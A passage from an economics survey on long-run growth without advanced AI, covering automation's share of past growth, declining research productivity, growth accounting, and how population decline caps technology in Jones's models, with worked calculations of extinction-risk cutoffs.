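People would be almost twice as rich on the exponential path as on the additive one by 2100, and about six times as rich by 2200. With γ at 2, Jones's extinction-risk cutoff would be 4.9 percent for steady growth of 2 percent, 5.3 percent on the exponential path, and 7.1 percent on the additive path.

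One more jump could erase the difference. Philippon puts the chance of a new technological era at 0.5 to 1 percent a year, or between a third and a little over a half for at least one by 2100. If a jump proportionally as large as the one in the 1930s came in 2060, output per person in 2100 would be 5.5 times its 2020 level, higher than on either of the other paths. A jump like Britain's in 1830 would raise it only from 2.3 to 2.4 times the 2020 level. Advanced AI is an obvious candidate for the next large jump, and a baseline without advanced AI has to leave out any jump it would cause.

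### How much of past growth came from automation?

If automation produced much of past growth, a future with less of it may not keep the historical rate. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explains why automation's contribution is hard to estimate. In the simplest model, automating more tasks raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income, yet both stayed fairly stable during the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation.

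Jones and Tonetti resolve this with a model in which tasks depend on one another. A factory with infinitely fast welding robots still can't ship cars faster than people can inspect them. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap, their share of total cost falls, and further improvement adds less and less. Growth continues only if machines also take over new tasks. To measure how quickly machines did this, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in different years. The automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023.

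They then estimated that if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity would have grown about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent.

That number depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if tasks are even harder to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti assume. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved the same machines just as fast with no new tasks to use them on. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and they already have. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a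 talk they gave in February, put automation's part in past growth at "around half". The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) put machines' lead in productivity growth at 5 percentage points a year or more, compared with 3 or more in the March draft, which uses a slightly different measure.

How much automation contributed to growth also depends on the definition. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. If only the switch counts, automation contributed nothing to growth. The 87 percent includes the later gains, which come because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have.

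Whichever figure is right, a baseline with no further automation could not keep growing at 2 percent under this model. In a rough calculation from its equations, with machines and people improving at their historical rates, productivity growth falls from about 1.4 percent a year to below 0.8 percent within ten years after automation stops advancing, and below 0.4 percent within twenty.

Even without transformative AI, firms could go on automating tasks at the old pace. In the closest case that Jones and Tonetti simulate, AI continues past automation, and growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on a constant growth trend. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent, but the path looks the same for the next 75 years. The simulation also assumes that the population grows by 1 percent a year throughout, which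 helps sustain the supply of ideas. Ordinary automation could therefore sustain 2 percent growth for several decades if the population grew that fast. A ban broad enough to stop ordinary automation would then cost much more than the usual baseline implies.

### Why modellers keep using 2 percent

Steady growth is easy to work with because it reduces the whole future without AI to one number, which allows formulas as short as Jones's. On Philippon's additive path, growth and interest rates both fall over time, so a modeller would need a computer to find a cutoff that Jones can derive in a few lines. A shared convention also lets readers compare studies without first accounting for differences in their forecasts. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, but in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* they still project the 1950–2024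 trend in world output per person to 2050 and plot five AI scenarios against it.

Assuming steady growth of about 2 percent a year causes the least error over short periods. The next forty years carry more than half the weight of all future welfare at an effective discount rate of 2 percent, but less than a tenth at 0.2 percent. By the end of those years, the steady path is only about 40 percent above the additive one.

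The direction of its bias is also known. Two percent is close to the highest growth path considered here, so assuming it tends to favour caution about AI. If adopting AI is the better choice in a model that assumes 2 percent growth without it, adoption would usually still be better if that growth were slower. A result that favours waiting is less secure, because it may depend on growth that does not happen.

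## Will growth slow because new ideas are getting harder to find?

American growth stayed near 2 percent a year while the country's research effort multiplied. This suggests that a fixed number of researchers would have produced less and less growth. Whether growth slows in the future depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long the number of researchers can keep rising.

### How research turns into growth

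Ideas differ from machines in that any number of people can use them at once. A million workers need a million computers, but a single spreadsheet program will serve them all. Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people are looking for new ones. Economists describe this search with an idea production function. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones writes it as

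growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, they find fewer than that. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder. If β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve to an eighth of what it was. This is the equation from the previous section in another form, with β equal to 1 − φ.

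The long-run growth rate follows in one step. For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the second at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

long-run growth of A = λ × (growth of R) / β.

If λ is 1, β is 3 and the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by about a third of a percent a year. Jones measures technology so that output per person eventually grows at the same rate. Living standards would therefore rise about a sixth as fast as modellers usually assume.

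The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that more researchers make people richer, but people keep getting richer only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Suppose a country doubles the share of its workers who do research and then holds it there. With β at 3, technology grows faster for a while, then returns to its old growth rate at a level about 26 percent higher than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect, in contrast to a growth effect, which changes the growth rate permanently. The share of people in research can't exceed 100 percent, so in the long run the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population.

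Better researchers could substitute for more researchers only if their skills kept growing exponentially. Jones points out that if parents knew twice as much, their children would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school.

### How much harder has research become?

Many growth theories set β at zero, so that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this assumption by measuring research productivity, the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They found that research productivity has fallen sharply, and reached the same conclusion in the published version (2020).

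A simple count of researchers would leave out laboratories and equipment and ignore differences in ability. Bloom and his co-authors therefore divided research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such men the money could have hired. For the whole country, their spending figure covers research and development along with software, books, music and films.

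On this measure, American research effort grew 4.3 percent a year from the 1930s onwards and ended up 23 times as large. Productivity growth fell by a little less than half over the same period. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. If that decline continued, a country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

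The table gives Bloom and colleagues' results for the whole economy and for several narrower cases. The crop figures count only research on seeds.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 percent | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 percent | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9 percent | 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3 percent | 6.3 |
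| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1 percent | 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4 percent | 2.5 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1 percent | 1.1 |

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which is growth of 35 percent a year. By 2014, keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Yet chips have the lowest β in the table. β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate of the technology, which for chips is roughly 7 percent divided by 35 percent. Research productivity fell quickly because chips improved so much, as demand for computing justified ever more research. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so each percentage gain made the next one harder by much more than it did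 for chips.

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on corn seeds increased 23-fold over four decades, while the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 52. The declines in research productivity are smaller if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, and for cotton, research productivity instead rises by 1.3 percent a year.

In medicine, too, research productivity has not fallen uniformly. Drug companies increased their research effort about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. For cancer, Bloom and his co-authors compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 but just over one in 2006. In the decade before 1985, however, research productivity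 had risen, which suggests that a new line of research can get easier before it gets harder.

The firm data cover more of the economy but are weaker evidence. Among 469 listed companies observed over three decades, research effort nearly quadrupled and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of nine. But companies that survive for three decades get older and larger, and mature companies tend to grow more slowly regardless of how productive their research is.

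### Does this mean that ideas are harder to find?

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review published by the OECD, Clancy found considerable agreement that a constant research effort does not produce a constant rate of improvement. The heated debate is mostly about what that means. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why steady percentage growth should be the standard. Bloom and his co-authors concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

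When β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to technology every year, so they are no less effective in absolute terms. For chips, β is 0.2, well below 1, so a fixed team would have made larger absolute gains each year than the year before. For the economy as a whole, β is 3, so a doubling of technology cuts the absolute gain from a given research effort to a quarter. The objection is therefore right about chips but wrong about the economy as a whole.

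The additive growth described in the previous section also requires research effort to keep growing. If productivity has risen by a constant amount each year, as Callum Jones and his co-authors concluded in 2026, while research effort grew by more than 4 percent a year, β is nearly 4. Growth could therefore fall below Philippon's additive path if research effort stopped growing.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* accepts that research productivity has fallen but disputes that this shows ideas are getting harder to find. Research productivity is the ratio of growth to researchers, so it would also fall if firms used new ideas less well or spent more of their research budgets on defending their market position, a possibility that Bloom and his co-authors mention. If so, better policy could restore some of the lost growth. But a forecast that assumes no such change in policy would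 be much the same under either explanation.

Errors in counting researchers would have to be very large to explain the result away. Productivity growth has not increased, so research productivity could be constant only if research effort had not increased either. For that to be true, the statistics for the 1930s would have to omit more than nine tenths of the research being done. They surely missed some, since engineers and tinkerers improved products without working in a research department. For chips, Bloom and his co-authors tried to limit the problem by including early firms that have since disappeared or faded. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Their alternative measures of industry-wide chip research increase by a factor of between 8 and 26.

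The wage adjustment is another weak point. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the cost of hiring a researcher of a given ability rose faster than average graduate pay, and research effort grew more slowly than the estimates suggest. If that cost rose one percentage point a year faster than average graduate pay, β for the economy would fall from 3.4 to about 2.5. With research effort growing by 1 percent a year and λ at 1, this would raise long-run growth from 0.3 percent to 0.4 percent a year.

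### Can new industries reset the difficulty?

Research productivity has fallen steeply in the national figures, as well as in studies of single technologies such as corn or chips. The national figures include the growth that new industries bring, which a study of one technology leaves out. Such a study could therefore show falling productivity even if people kept making up for diminishing returns by inventing new technologies, as when steam gave way to electricity and later to semiconductors.

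In the late 1990s, several theorists proposed that research productivity is constant within each product and falls only in the national figures. A larger economy makes more products, so total research can grow without research per product growing. The national figures would then be consistent with fully endogenous growth theory, in which β is zero and a permanent increase in research effort raises growth permanently. The case studies and the firm data are evidence against this proposal, since research effort also rose sharply for individual crops, chips and companies. Fewer than 5 percent of the firms had roughly constant research productivity.

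The search for new products might still be as productive as ever, if all the additional researchers have gone into improving existing products and the number creating new ones has stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors think this unlikely, because a growing economy would have good reason to put more people into such productive research. There is strong evidence that the economy as a whole has needed more research to keep growing, but weaker evidence that every kind of research has become harder.

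### Which sources of past growth were temporary?

Falling research productivity need not slow growth if research effort rises fast enough to offset it. Economists use growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources, to judge whether effort can rise that fast. Jones (2002) did this for American growth between 1953 and 1993, and Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, extended the accounts to 2007. They estimated that new ideas added 1.61 percentage points a year to growth while the number of researchers grew by 4.2 percent a year. If the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, only about 0.4 points of that contribution came from having more people, and 1.2 points came from putting a larger share of them into research.

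In his later review, Jones also included the gains from better use of talent as job discrimination declined. The earlier accounts had left these gains out, which made the contribution of ideas look larger. His estimates for American growth since about 1950 are as follows.

| Source of growth | Points a year, out of 2.0 | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Years of schooling have already levelled off among younger people |
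| More of the population in work | 0.2 | Until most people who could work do |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Until the remaining barriers are gone |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | Until the share stops rising |
| Population growth | 0.3 | As long as the population grows |

Only population growth, the source in the last row, can continue to raise output per person indefinitely. If the other sources ended and the population kept growing by 1 percent a year, output per person would eventually grow by 0.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Jones (2023) gave central bankers a similar warning at the Jackson Hole symposium.

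The gains from schooling are the closest to ending. Americans born in the 1880s spent about 7 years in education and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but more recent generations have not spent longer. The average worker will still become somewhat better educated as older, less educated workers retire. The share of the population in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent, largely because of a one-time shift of women into paid jobs. Nobody can tell when the gains from better use of talent will end, because there is no good measure of how much talent is still wasted.

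The share of workers in research has the most room to rise, since only one or two people in every thousand worldwide do research. But growth in the number of researchers has already slowed in rich countries. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from then until 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. With Russia and China included, it slowed only from 3.2 percent in 1991–2003 to 3.0 percent afterwards. The figures that include China are more relevant the more its research has advanced the frontier rather than helped the country catch up.

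These accounts are less precise than they look. Jones "pencil[s] in" the 0.3 points for talent from one study of occupations. He also assumes that the ratio of λ to β is a third, rather than estimating it, and works backwards to find that the share of workers in research grew by 2 percent a year. At one point he attributes perhaps 45 percent of growth to this rising share, although 0.7 out of 2 points is only about a third.

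The ratio of λ to β matters more than either exponent alone. If past growth was steady, this ratio equals the past growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. Jones's figures of 1 percent and 3 percent give a third, and Fernald and Jones's figures give 0.38. If research effort had grown by only 1.5 percent a year, the ratio would be two thirds, and with the workforce growing by 1 percent a year, long-run growth would be two thirds of a percent. If research effort had grown no faster than the workforce, ideas could keep contributing the full 1 percent for as long as the workforce grew by 1 percent a year. Correcting for undercounted early research therefore makes the likely slowdown shallower, but it doesn't eliminate the fall in research productivity.

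### Two other explanations for a slowdown

The economic historian Robert Gordon bases his growth forecast on the effects of past inventions. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed daily life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that can happen only once, such as the arrival of indoor plumbing and the move from horses to jets. Computers brought a second, smaller wave of change. Bloom and colleagues summarise his view of this wave as a temporary burst between 1996 and 2004, after which productivity growth would at best return to the lower rates of 1973–1996.

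Gordon also expects several other factors to slow growth, including an ageing population, stalled progress in education, public debt and inequality. He forecast that output per person would grow 0.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2040, but that the median American's disposable income would grow only 0.3 percent a year. The welfare models in this field use average consumption, so the 0.8 percent figure is the closer match. A modeller who used the 0.3 percent figure would count a change in the distribution of income as a fall in average growth.

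His history is better at explaining why growth was unusually fast in the twentieth century than at predicting growth in the twenty-first. Indoor plumbing can't be invented again, but that is little evidence about what else people might invent. The idea production function has the advantage of not requiring anyone to list future inventions, but it assumes that research effort will produce new ideas in roughly the same way as it has in the past.

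In *Fully Grown* (2020), Dietrich Vollrath argues that American growth slowed largely as a result of economic success. Growth per person fell from about 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1 percent in the early twenty-first. He attributes roughly two thirds of the fall to slower growth in human capital, which includes education and the number of workers relative to the population. Families had fewer children, so fewer young workers replaced the baby boomers as they aged. He attributes a smaller part to richer consumers spending more on services such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. In his view, reversing these changes to speed up growth would not necessarily make people better off.

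Vollrath's explanation doesn't require ideas to have become harder to find in recent decades. It fits the growth accounts fairly well, since schooling and employment together contributed 0.7 of the 2 percentage points of earlier growth and both have largely stopped contributing. The two explanations differ more in what they imply about future growth. Once the baby boomers have retired, the ratio of workers to population will fall more slowly and some growth may return. Growing difficulty in research would continue after the age structure stabilized.

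### How fast would growth slow?

To use a low long-run growth rate, a modeller also needs to know how quickly growth would fall towards it. Jones calculates how long growth would take to fall halfway from 2 percent to a long-run rate of 1 percent. It takes 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and about two centuries if β is 0.2, the value that describes chips.

In Jones's example the research workforce still grows quickly, by 3 percent a year when β is 3. If it grew by only 1 percent, technology growth would fall toward a third of a percent but would take longer to get there. Starting from the 1 percent that ideas now contribute, growth would take 29 years to fall halfway, according to his formula. Slower technology growth partly slows the decline, because ideas get harder to find only as technology advances. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, so that λ is 0.5 and β is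 1.5, falling halfway takes 58 years, although the long-run growth rate is the same.

The next table uses the idea production function, with λ = 1 and β = 3, to compare three possible futures with steady growth. The results are new calculations. In the gradual case, growth in research effort falls from 3 to 1 percent a year over fifty years, and the gains from schooling, employment and talent fade out over thirty. In the middle case, those gains end now, but research effort keeps growing by 3 percent a year. In the abrupt case, those gains end now and growth in research effort drops immediately to 1 percent a year. The last column gives Jones's extinction-risk cutoff with a utility curvature of 2, an effective discount rate of 2 percent and AI growth of 10 percent.

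| Path | Growth now | Growth in 25 years | Growth in 75 years | Income in 75 years (today = 1) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 4.5 | 4.9 percent |
| Gradual slowdown | 2.0 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.6 percent | 2.1 | 6.8 percent |
| Research keeps growing | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.0 percent | 2.1 | 7.3 percent |
| Abrupt slowdown | 1.0 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.5 percent | 1.6 | 8.5 percent |

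Even in the abrupt case, growth is still well above 0.3 percent after 75 years. Using 0.3 percent from the start would therefore exaggerate the slowdown, while using 2 percent throughout would leave it out. Most of the difference between the steady path and the others arises because gains from sources other than research end, as some already have. The fall below 1 percent is slower and more speculative, because it depends on when countries stop increasing the share of their workers in research.

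Growth of around 1 percent a year by mid-century is therefore a reasonable reading of this evidence, with lower rates likely later if research effort slows. For a planner who discounts welfare at 2 percent a year, the exact timing of the slowdown matters less than whether growth slows at all. The three slowing paths have cutoffs within two percentage points of one another, all well above the cutoff for steady growth. But two of the three assume that the research workforce will grow by 1 percent a year indefinitely, which it can't do if the population stops growing.

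## Would a shrinking population bring growth to an end?

World population will probably peak this century. In the central projection of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), it rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN estimates an 80 percent chance of a peak before 2100, up from around 30 percent a decade earlier. It still listed this edition as current in October 2026.

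Recent editions have repeatedly lowered the projection. The 2019 edition had population still growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion, and the 2022 edition had it peaking at 10.4 billion in 2086, according to the chart website Voronoi. Births have since fallen faster than the 2024 edition projected. That edition put world fertility at 2.3 births per woman, and *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, estimates that the rate had dropped to 2.2 by 2025. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself where few children die, and the world as a whole needs slightly more.

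*Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) concludes that global fertility had probably fallen below replacement by 2026, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. Fernández-Villaverde's magazine essay *The Luxury of Children* (2026) dates the crossing to 2025, and the data are too rough to settle which year is right. *Terra Incognita* fits a statistical model to data from 236 countries and territories since 1950. It finds a country-specific downward trend in 219 of them and no sign of levelling off in any. According to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

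That is close to the United Nations' low-fertility scenario, in which population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, an average decline of half a percent a year. The UN's central projection is higher partly because it assumes that birth rates will recover somewhat in countries where they are now very low. Fernández-Villaverde says this assumption "does not make a lot of sense", according to AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, which gives South Korea as an example.

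Even with fertility below replacement, population keeps growing for decades because large generations born earlier are still reaching childbearing age. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of the growth it expects up to 2054 to this momentum.

### The ceiling on technology

Growth theory usually assumes a constant or growing population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if it shrinks at a constant rate, η (eta). Everyone in his model has some chance of finding ideas, so research effort shrinks along with the population. If g is today's growth rate and A₀ today's level of technology, the idea production function becomes

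growth rate of A = g × e^(−ληt) × (A/A₀)^(−β).

To solve it, multiply both sides by (A/A₀)^β and add up the result over all future years. The shrinking term e^(−ληt) adds up to 1/(λη), which is finite, so technology can rise only to a ceiling of

A*/A₀ = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β).

If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, the total number of years that people live from now on will equal what today's population would live in a century if it stayed the same size. When λ is 1, people will therefore do only one more century's worth of research at today's pace, however long humanity lasts.

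Suppose growth starts at 2 percent, β is 3 and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. The ceiling is then the cube root of 7, so people would never be more than about 1.9 times as rich as today. If the population shrinks by half a percent a year instead, the ceiling is the cube root of 13, or about 2.4 times today's level. In both cases living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

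| Population | β | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Income after 100 years (today = 1) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0.50 percent | 0.29 percent | 1.9 | None |
| Falling 0.5 percent a year | 3 | 0.43 percent | 0.21 percent | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Falling 1 percent a year | 3 | 0.36 percent | 0.15 percent | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Falling 1 percent a year | 0 | 1.21 percent | 0.74 percent | 3.5 | 7.4 |

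These are new calculations from Jones's formulas, all starting from 2 percent growth. With a constant population, living standards rise without limit, but so slowly that a tenfold increase would take more than 16,000 years. Growth slows in the first three rows mostly because research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whether the population holds steady or shrinks makes little difference for the first fifty years.

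Even if β is zero, so that a constant population would sustain 2 percent growth forever, growth with a shrinking population hits a ceiling at e^(g/η). The Empty Planet result therefore holds whether or not ideas are getting harder to find, a disputed question that affects only the height of the ceiling.

The 2 percent starting rate is generous, since it assumes that ideas account for all of today's growth. Jones starts from 1 percent, which is about what ideas contribute in his growth accounts. He finds that if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, income would end up 60 to 90 percent higher than today, or 170 percent higher if β is zero. He says technology would take 85 to 133 years to rise halfway to its ceiling, or about 250 years if β is zero. Those times seem to correspond to a population decline of half a percent a year. For a decline of 1 percent, his formula gives 49 to 73 years,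 or 97 if β is zero.

If generations are 30 years apart, a lasting fertility rate of 1.8 children per woman shrinks a population by about 0.5 percent a year, a rate of 1.5 by about 1.1 percent and a rate of 1.2 by nearly 2 percent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that fertility might settle near 1.5 in northern Europe, 1.2 in Latin America and 1 in East Asia, and that only very religious societies will sustain 1.8. If the whole world settled at 1.2, the ceiling in the main example would be only 1.6 times today's income.

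All these ceilings assume that people never forget what they have learned. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out in 1993 that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years of isolation, though he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. A shrinking modern population would have far better records, but it would still need people who know how to use them.

### When good policy comes too late

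Jones then lets people choose how many children to have. Parents in his model have children because they love them, and ignore the chance that a child will have an idea useful to everyone else. A planner who took those ideas into account would want larger families. In Jones's example, the population shrinks by half a percent a year if parents decide, while the planner would have it grow by 1.16 percent a year. Under the planner, income per person would grow by 0.43 percent a year indefinitely.

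If a society waits too long to adopt the planner's policy, however, the best policy changes. As the population shrinks and the stock of knowledge grows, each additional child adds a smaller percentage to that stock. Once technology is growing by less than about 0.1 percent a year, the ideas that more children would bring are no longer worth the time it takes to raise those children. From then on, even the planner lets the population eventually shrink and living standards level off.

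In a rough calculation from Jones's equations, an economy that starts with 2 percent growth and a population shrinking by half a percent a year would reach this trap only after about 260 years, when just over a quarter of today's population would be left. An economy that starts with 1 percent growth would reach it only about twenty years sooner.

"Too late" here means that the planner no longer thinks it worthwhile for people to have more children, though they still could. This is because children matter in the model only for the ideas they produce and the pleasure their families take in them. A planner who valued additional lives for their own sake might still choose to rebuild the population. The policy would be demanding at any date, since the planner would raise the share of time that people in the example spend having and raising children from an eighth to almost half. Jones warns that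 in other models the best level of fertility can be lower than the one parents choose.

### Better researchers, or more of them

A smaller population could make up for its size by being better educated only if skills kept growing exponentially, and Jones gives a reason to doubt that they can. In a standard equation for how people build skills by studying, an exponent sets how much existing skills help them learn more. Skills level off if the exponent is below 1, explode if it is above 1, and grow steadily only if it is exactly 1. Steady growth would require the returns to schooling to rise across generations, and Jones knows of no evidence that they do.

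That rules out education as a permanent source of growth, but it can still help for decades. Many people who might have become good researchers live in countries with poor schools, and better schooling there would increase the supply of ideas even if the best-educated countries had reached their limit.

A rising share of researchers in the population could postpone stagnation for longer. The share is now one or two people in a thousand. If it grew by 1 percent a year, it would exactly offset a population decline of 1 percent a year, and it could do so for more than three centuries before one person in twenty was a researcher. For research effort to grow by 1 percent a year despite the decline, the share would have to grow by 2 percent a year, which would bring it to one in twenty in about 175 years. As a matter of arithmetic, then, research effort doesn't have to fall in this century or the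 next.

More researchers would raise the ceiling on income, but less than proportionally, because ideas get harder to find. If the share of people in research rose tenfold tomorrow and stayed there, the ceiling in the main example would rise from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's income.

The share of people working in research might also fall. In a 2017 model by Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida, people leave research as the population declines, and technological progress stops. A smaller population is also a smaller market, which gives firms less reason to invent things. According to an interview summary in The Freedom Frequency, Fernández-Villaverde expects pensions and health care for a growing number of retired voters to crowd out spending on schools, among other things. Research budgets could shrink for the same reason. However, people can keep moving to cities while the total population falls.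 Jones notes that this could delay stagnation if city dwellers produce more than their share of new ideas.

### Will birth rates recover?

The population won't shrink forever if people start having more children again. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) looked for past rebounds by comparing how many children women of each generation had over their lifetimes. Where this number had fallen low, it had not rebounded.

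Lifetime fertility is a better test than annual fertility, which drops when women postpone having children and recovers when they have them later. Government payments may persuade parents to have children sooner without persuading them to have more. Geruso and Spears find that such policies can have large effects on annual birth rates while leaving the lifetime average much the same. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect little more than a small rebound from postponed births unless society changes greatly.

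Geruso and Spears also wrote *After the Spike* (2025), a book that argues against letting the world's population dwindle. They point out in their article that any steady fertility rate below two children per couple makes the population shrink indefinitely, even if fertility stops falling. A chart from the article, reproduced in asator's *Immer weniger Babies*, has births falling from a peak of 146 million a year in 2012 to 16 million by 2300. That is an average decline of about 0.8 percent a year, within the range the table covers.

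The lack of past rebounds is good evidence about the next few decades but much weaker evidence about the next few centuries. Very low fertility is recent, so there have been few chances for it to reverse. A change among a minority of women can also move the average a lot. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick explain the fall with an example in which average fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3 although three quarters of women have exactly as many children as before. The same arithmetic would apply to a rise. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back to 2.1, and a family with two children has no way of noticing that a stable population requires slightly more than two per woman.

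The population could also recover through selection. If some groups have large families and their children do the same, those groups will make up a growing share of the population. Jones cites ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group that now makes up 1 percent of the world's population grew by 2 percent a year while everyone else declined by 1 percent, world population would fall for about 130 years, to around 40 percent of its starting size, before growing again. With β at 3, economic growth would eventually return to about two thirds of a percent a year.

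The selection argument works only if nearly all the children stay in the group and keep its habits, even after it has become the majority. It also assumes that members of the group would do as much research as other people. Selection is a serious objection to the claim that humanity will vanish, but it would come too late to prevent a long period of very slow growth.

Some demographers doubt that recovery is necessary. In a 2026 commentary described in IIASA's *Is low fertility really economic threat*, Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz agree that the evidence gives no reason to expect a rebound, but argue that lasting low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable. The economist Adair Turner has made a similar case, according to *Experts* (Nater 2026), an article for an advocacy group. They may well be right about a single country, which can use ideas from the rest of the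 world, but the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas. Still, in Jones's model, living standards over the next few decades would be only slightly lower with a shrinking population than with a constant one, which gives these critics some support.

### Growth from capital instead of ideas

In a few published models, income per person keeps growing as the population declines, because fewer people share the capital stock (machines and buildings) and each has more to work with. Sasaki and Hoshida get permanent growth this way even though technological progress ends in their model. Thomas Christiaans found something similar in 2011 in a model where a larger capital stock also makes the economy more productive.

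Jones objects that Sasaki and Hoshida assume capital never wears out. If it does, population decline alone can keep raising capital per person only when the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. Capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while he expects populations to decline by perhaps 1 percent or less. Even a world with one child per woman would shrink by only about 2.5 percent a year, so population seems unable to fall fast enough.

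Land and minerals don't wear out in the same way, and Sasaki has also studied a model with natural resources. Jones replies by asking whether Robinson Crusoe, alone on the earth with more land than he could ever farm, would have an extremely high income. If machines and resources are poor substitutes for people, even an infinite amount of them per person produces a finite income, and lasting growth again has to come from better technology. A shrinking population may get a useful one-time gain from having more capital and land per person, but these models don't show that this could sustain ordinary growth.

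Jones told a conference in 2022 that his result was "not a prediction but rather a study of one force". He said it might be changed by new technology that affects births and deaths, selection for high fertility, or AI that produces ideas without people. A baseline without transformative AI excludes most of that last possibility.

### When would stagnation matter?

When research effort starts to fall depends on where the researchers come from. Many of today's leading research countries already have fertility well below replacement, and China's population fell by 3.4 million in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. Research effort could start to fall well before world population peaks if research stayed concentrated in those countries, or well after the peak if India and Africa trained many more researchers.

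Suppose the number of researchers stays constant until the mid-2050s and then falls by 1 percent a year, with growth starting at 2 percent, λ at 1 and β at 3. Income would be only about 3 percent lower in 2100, and about 14 percent lower by 2200, than if the number had stayed constant. With a utility curvature of 2, the gap in 2100 is equivalent to about 0.3 percent of a year's utility. At an effective discount rate of 2 percent, everything after 2100 carries only 22 percent of the weight of all future welfare. The eventual end of growth therefore has little effect on the results of such a model.

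Whether the population shrinks or stays constant matters more to a planner who discounts welfare at 0.2 percent a year, and so places 70 percent of the weight on the years after 2200. A thousand years from now, people in the constant population would be 3.9 times as rich as today, while income in the shrinking one would have levelled off at about 2.1 times today's level. Both groups would still be much poorer than in the usual baseline, where income rises 33-fold by 2200. The larger loss comes when research effort stops growing, which could happen whether the population settles at 9 or 10 billion or begins to fall.

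## Could growth speed up again without advanced AI?

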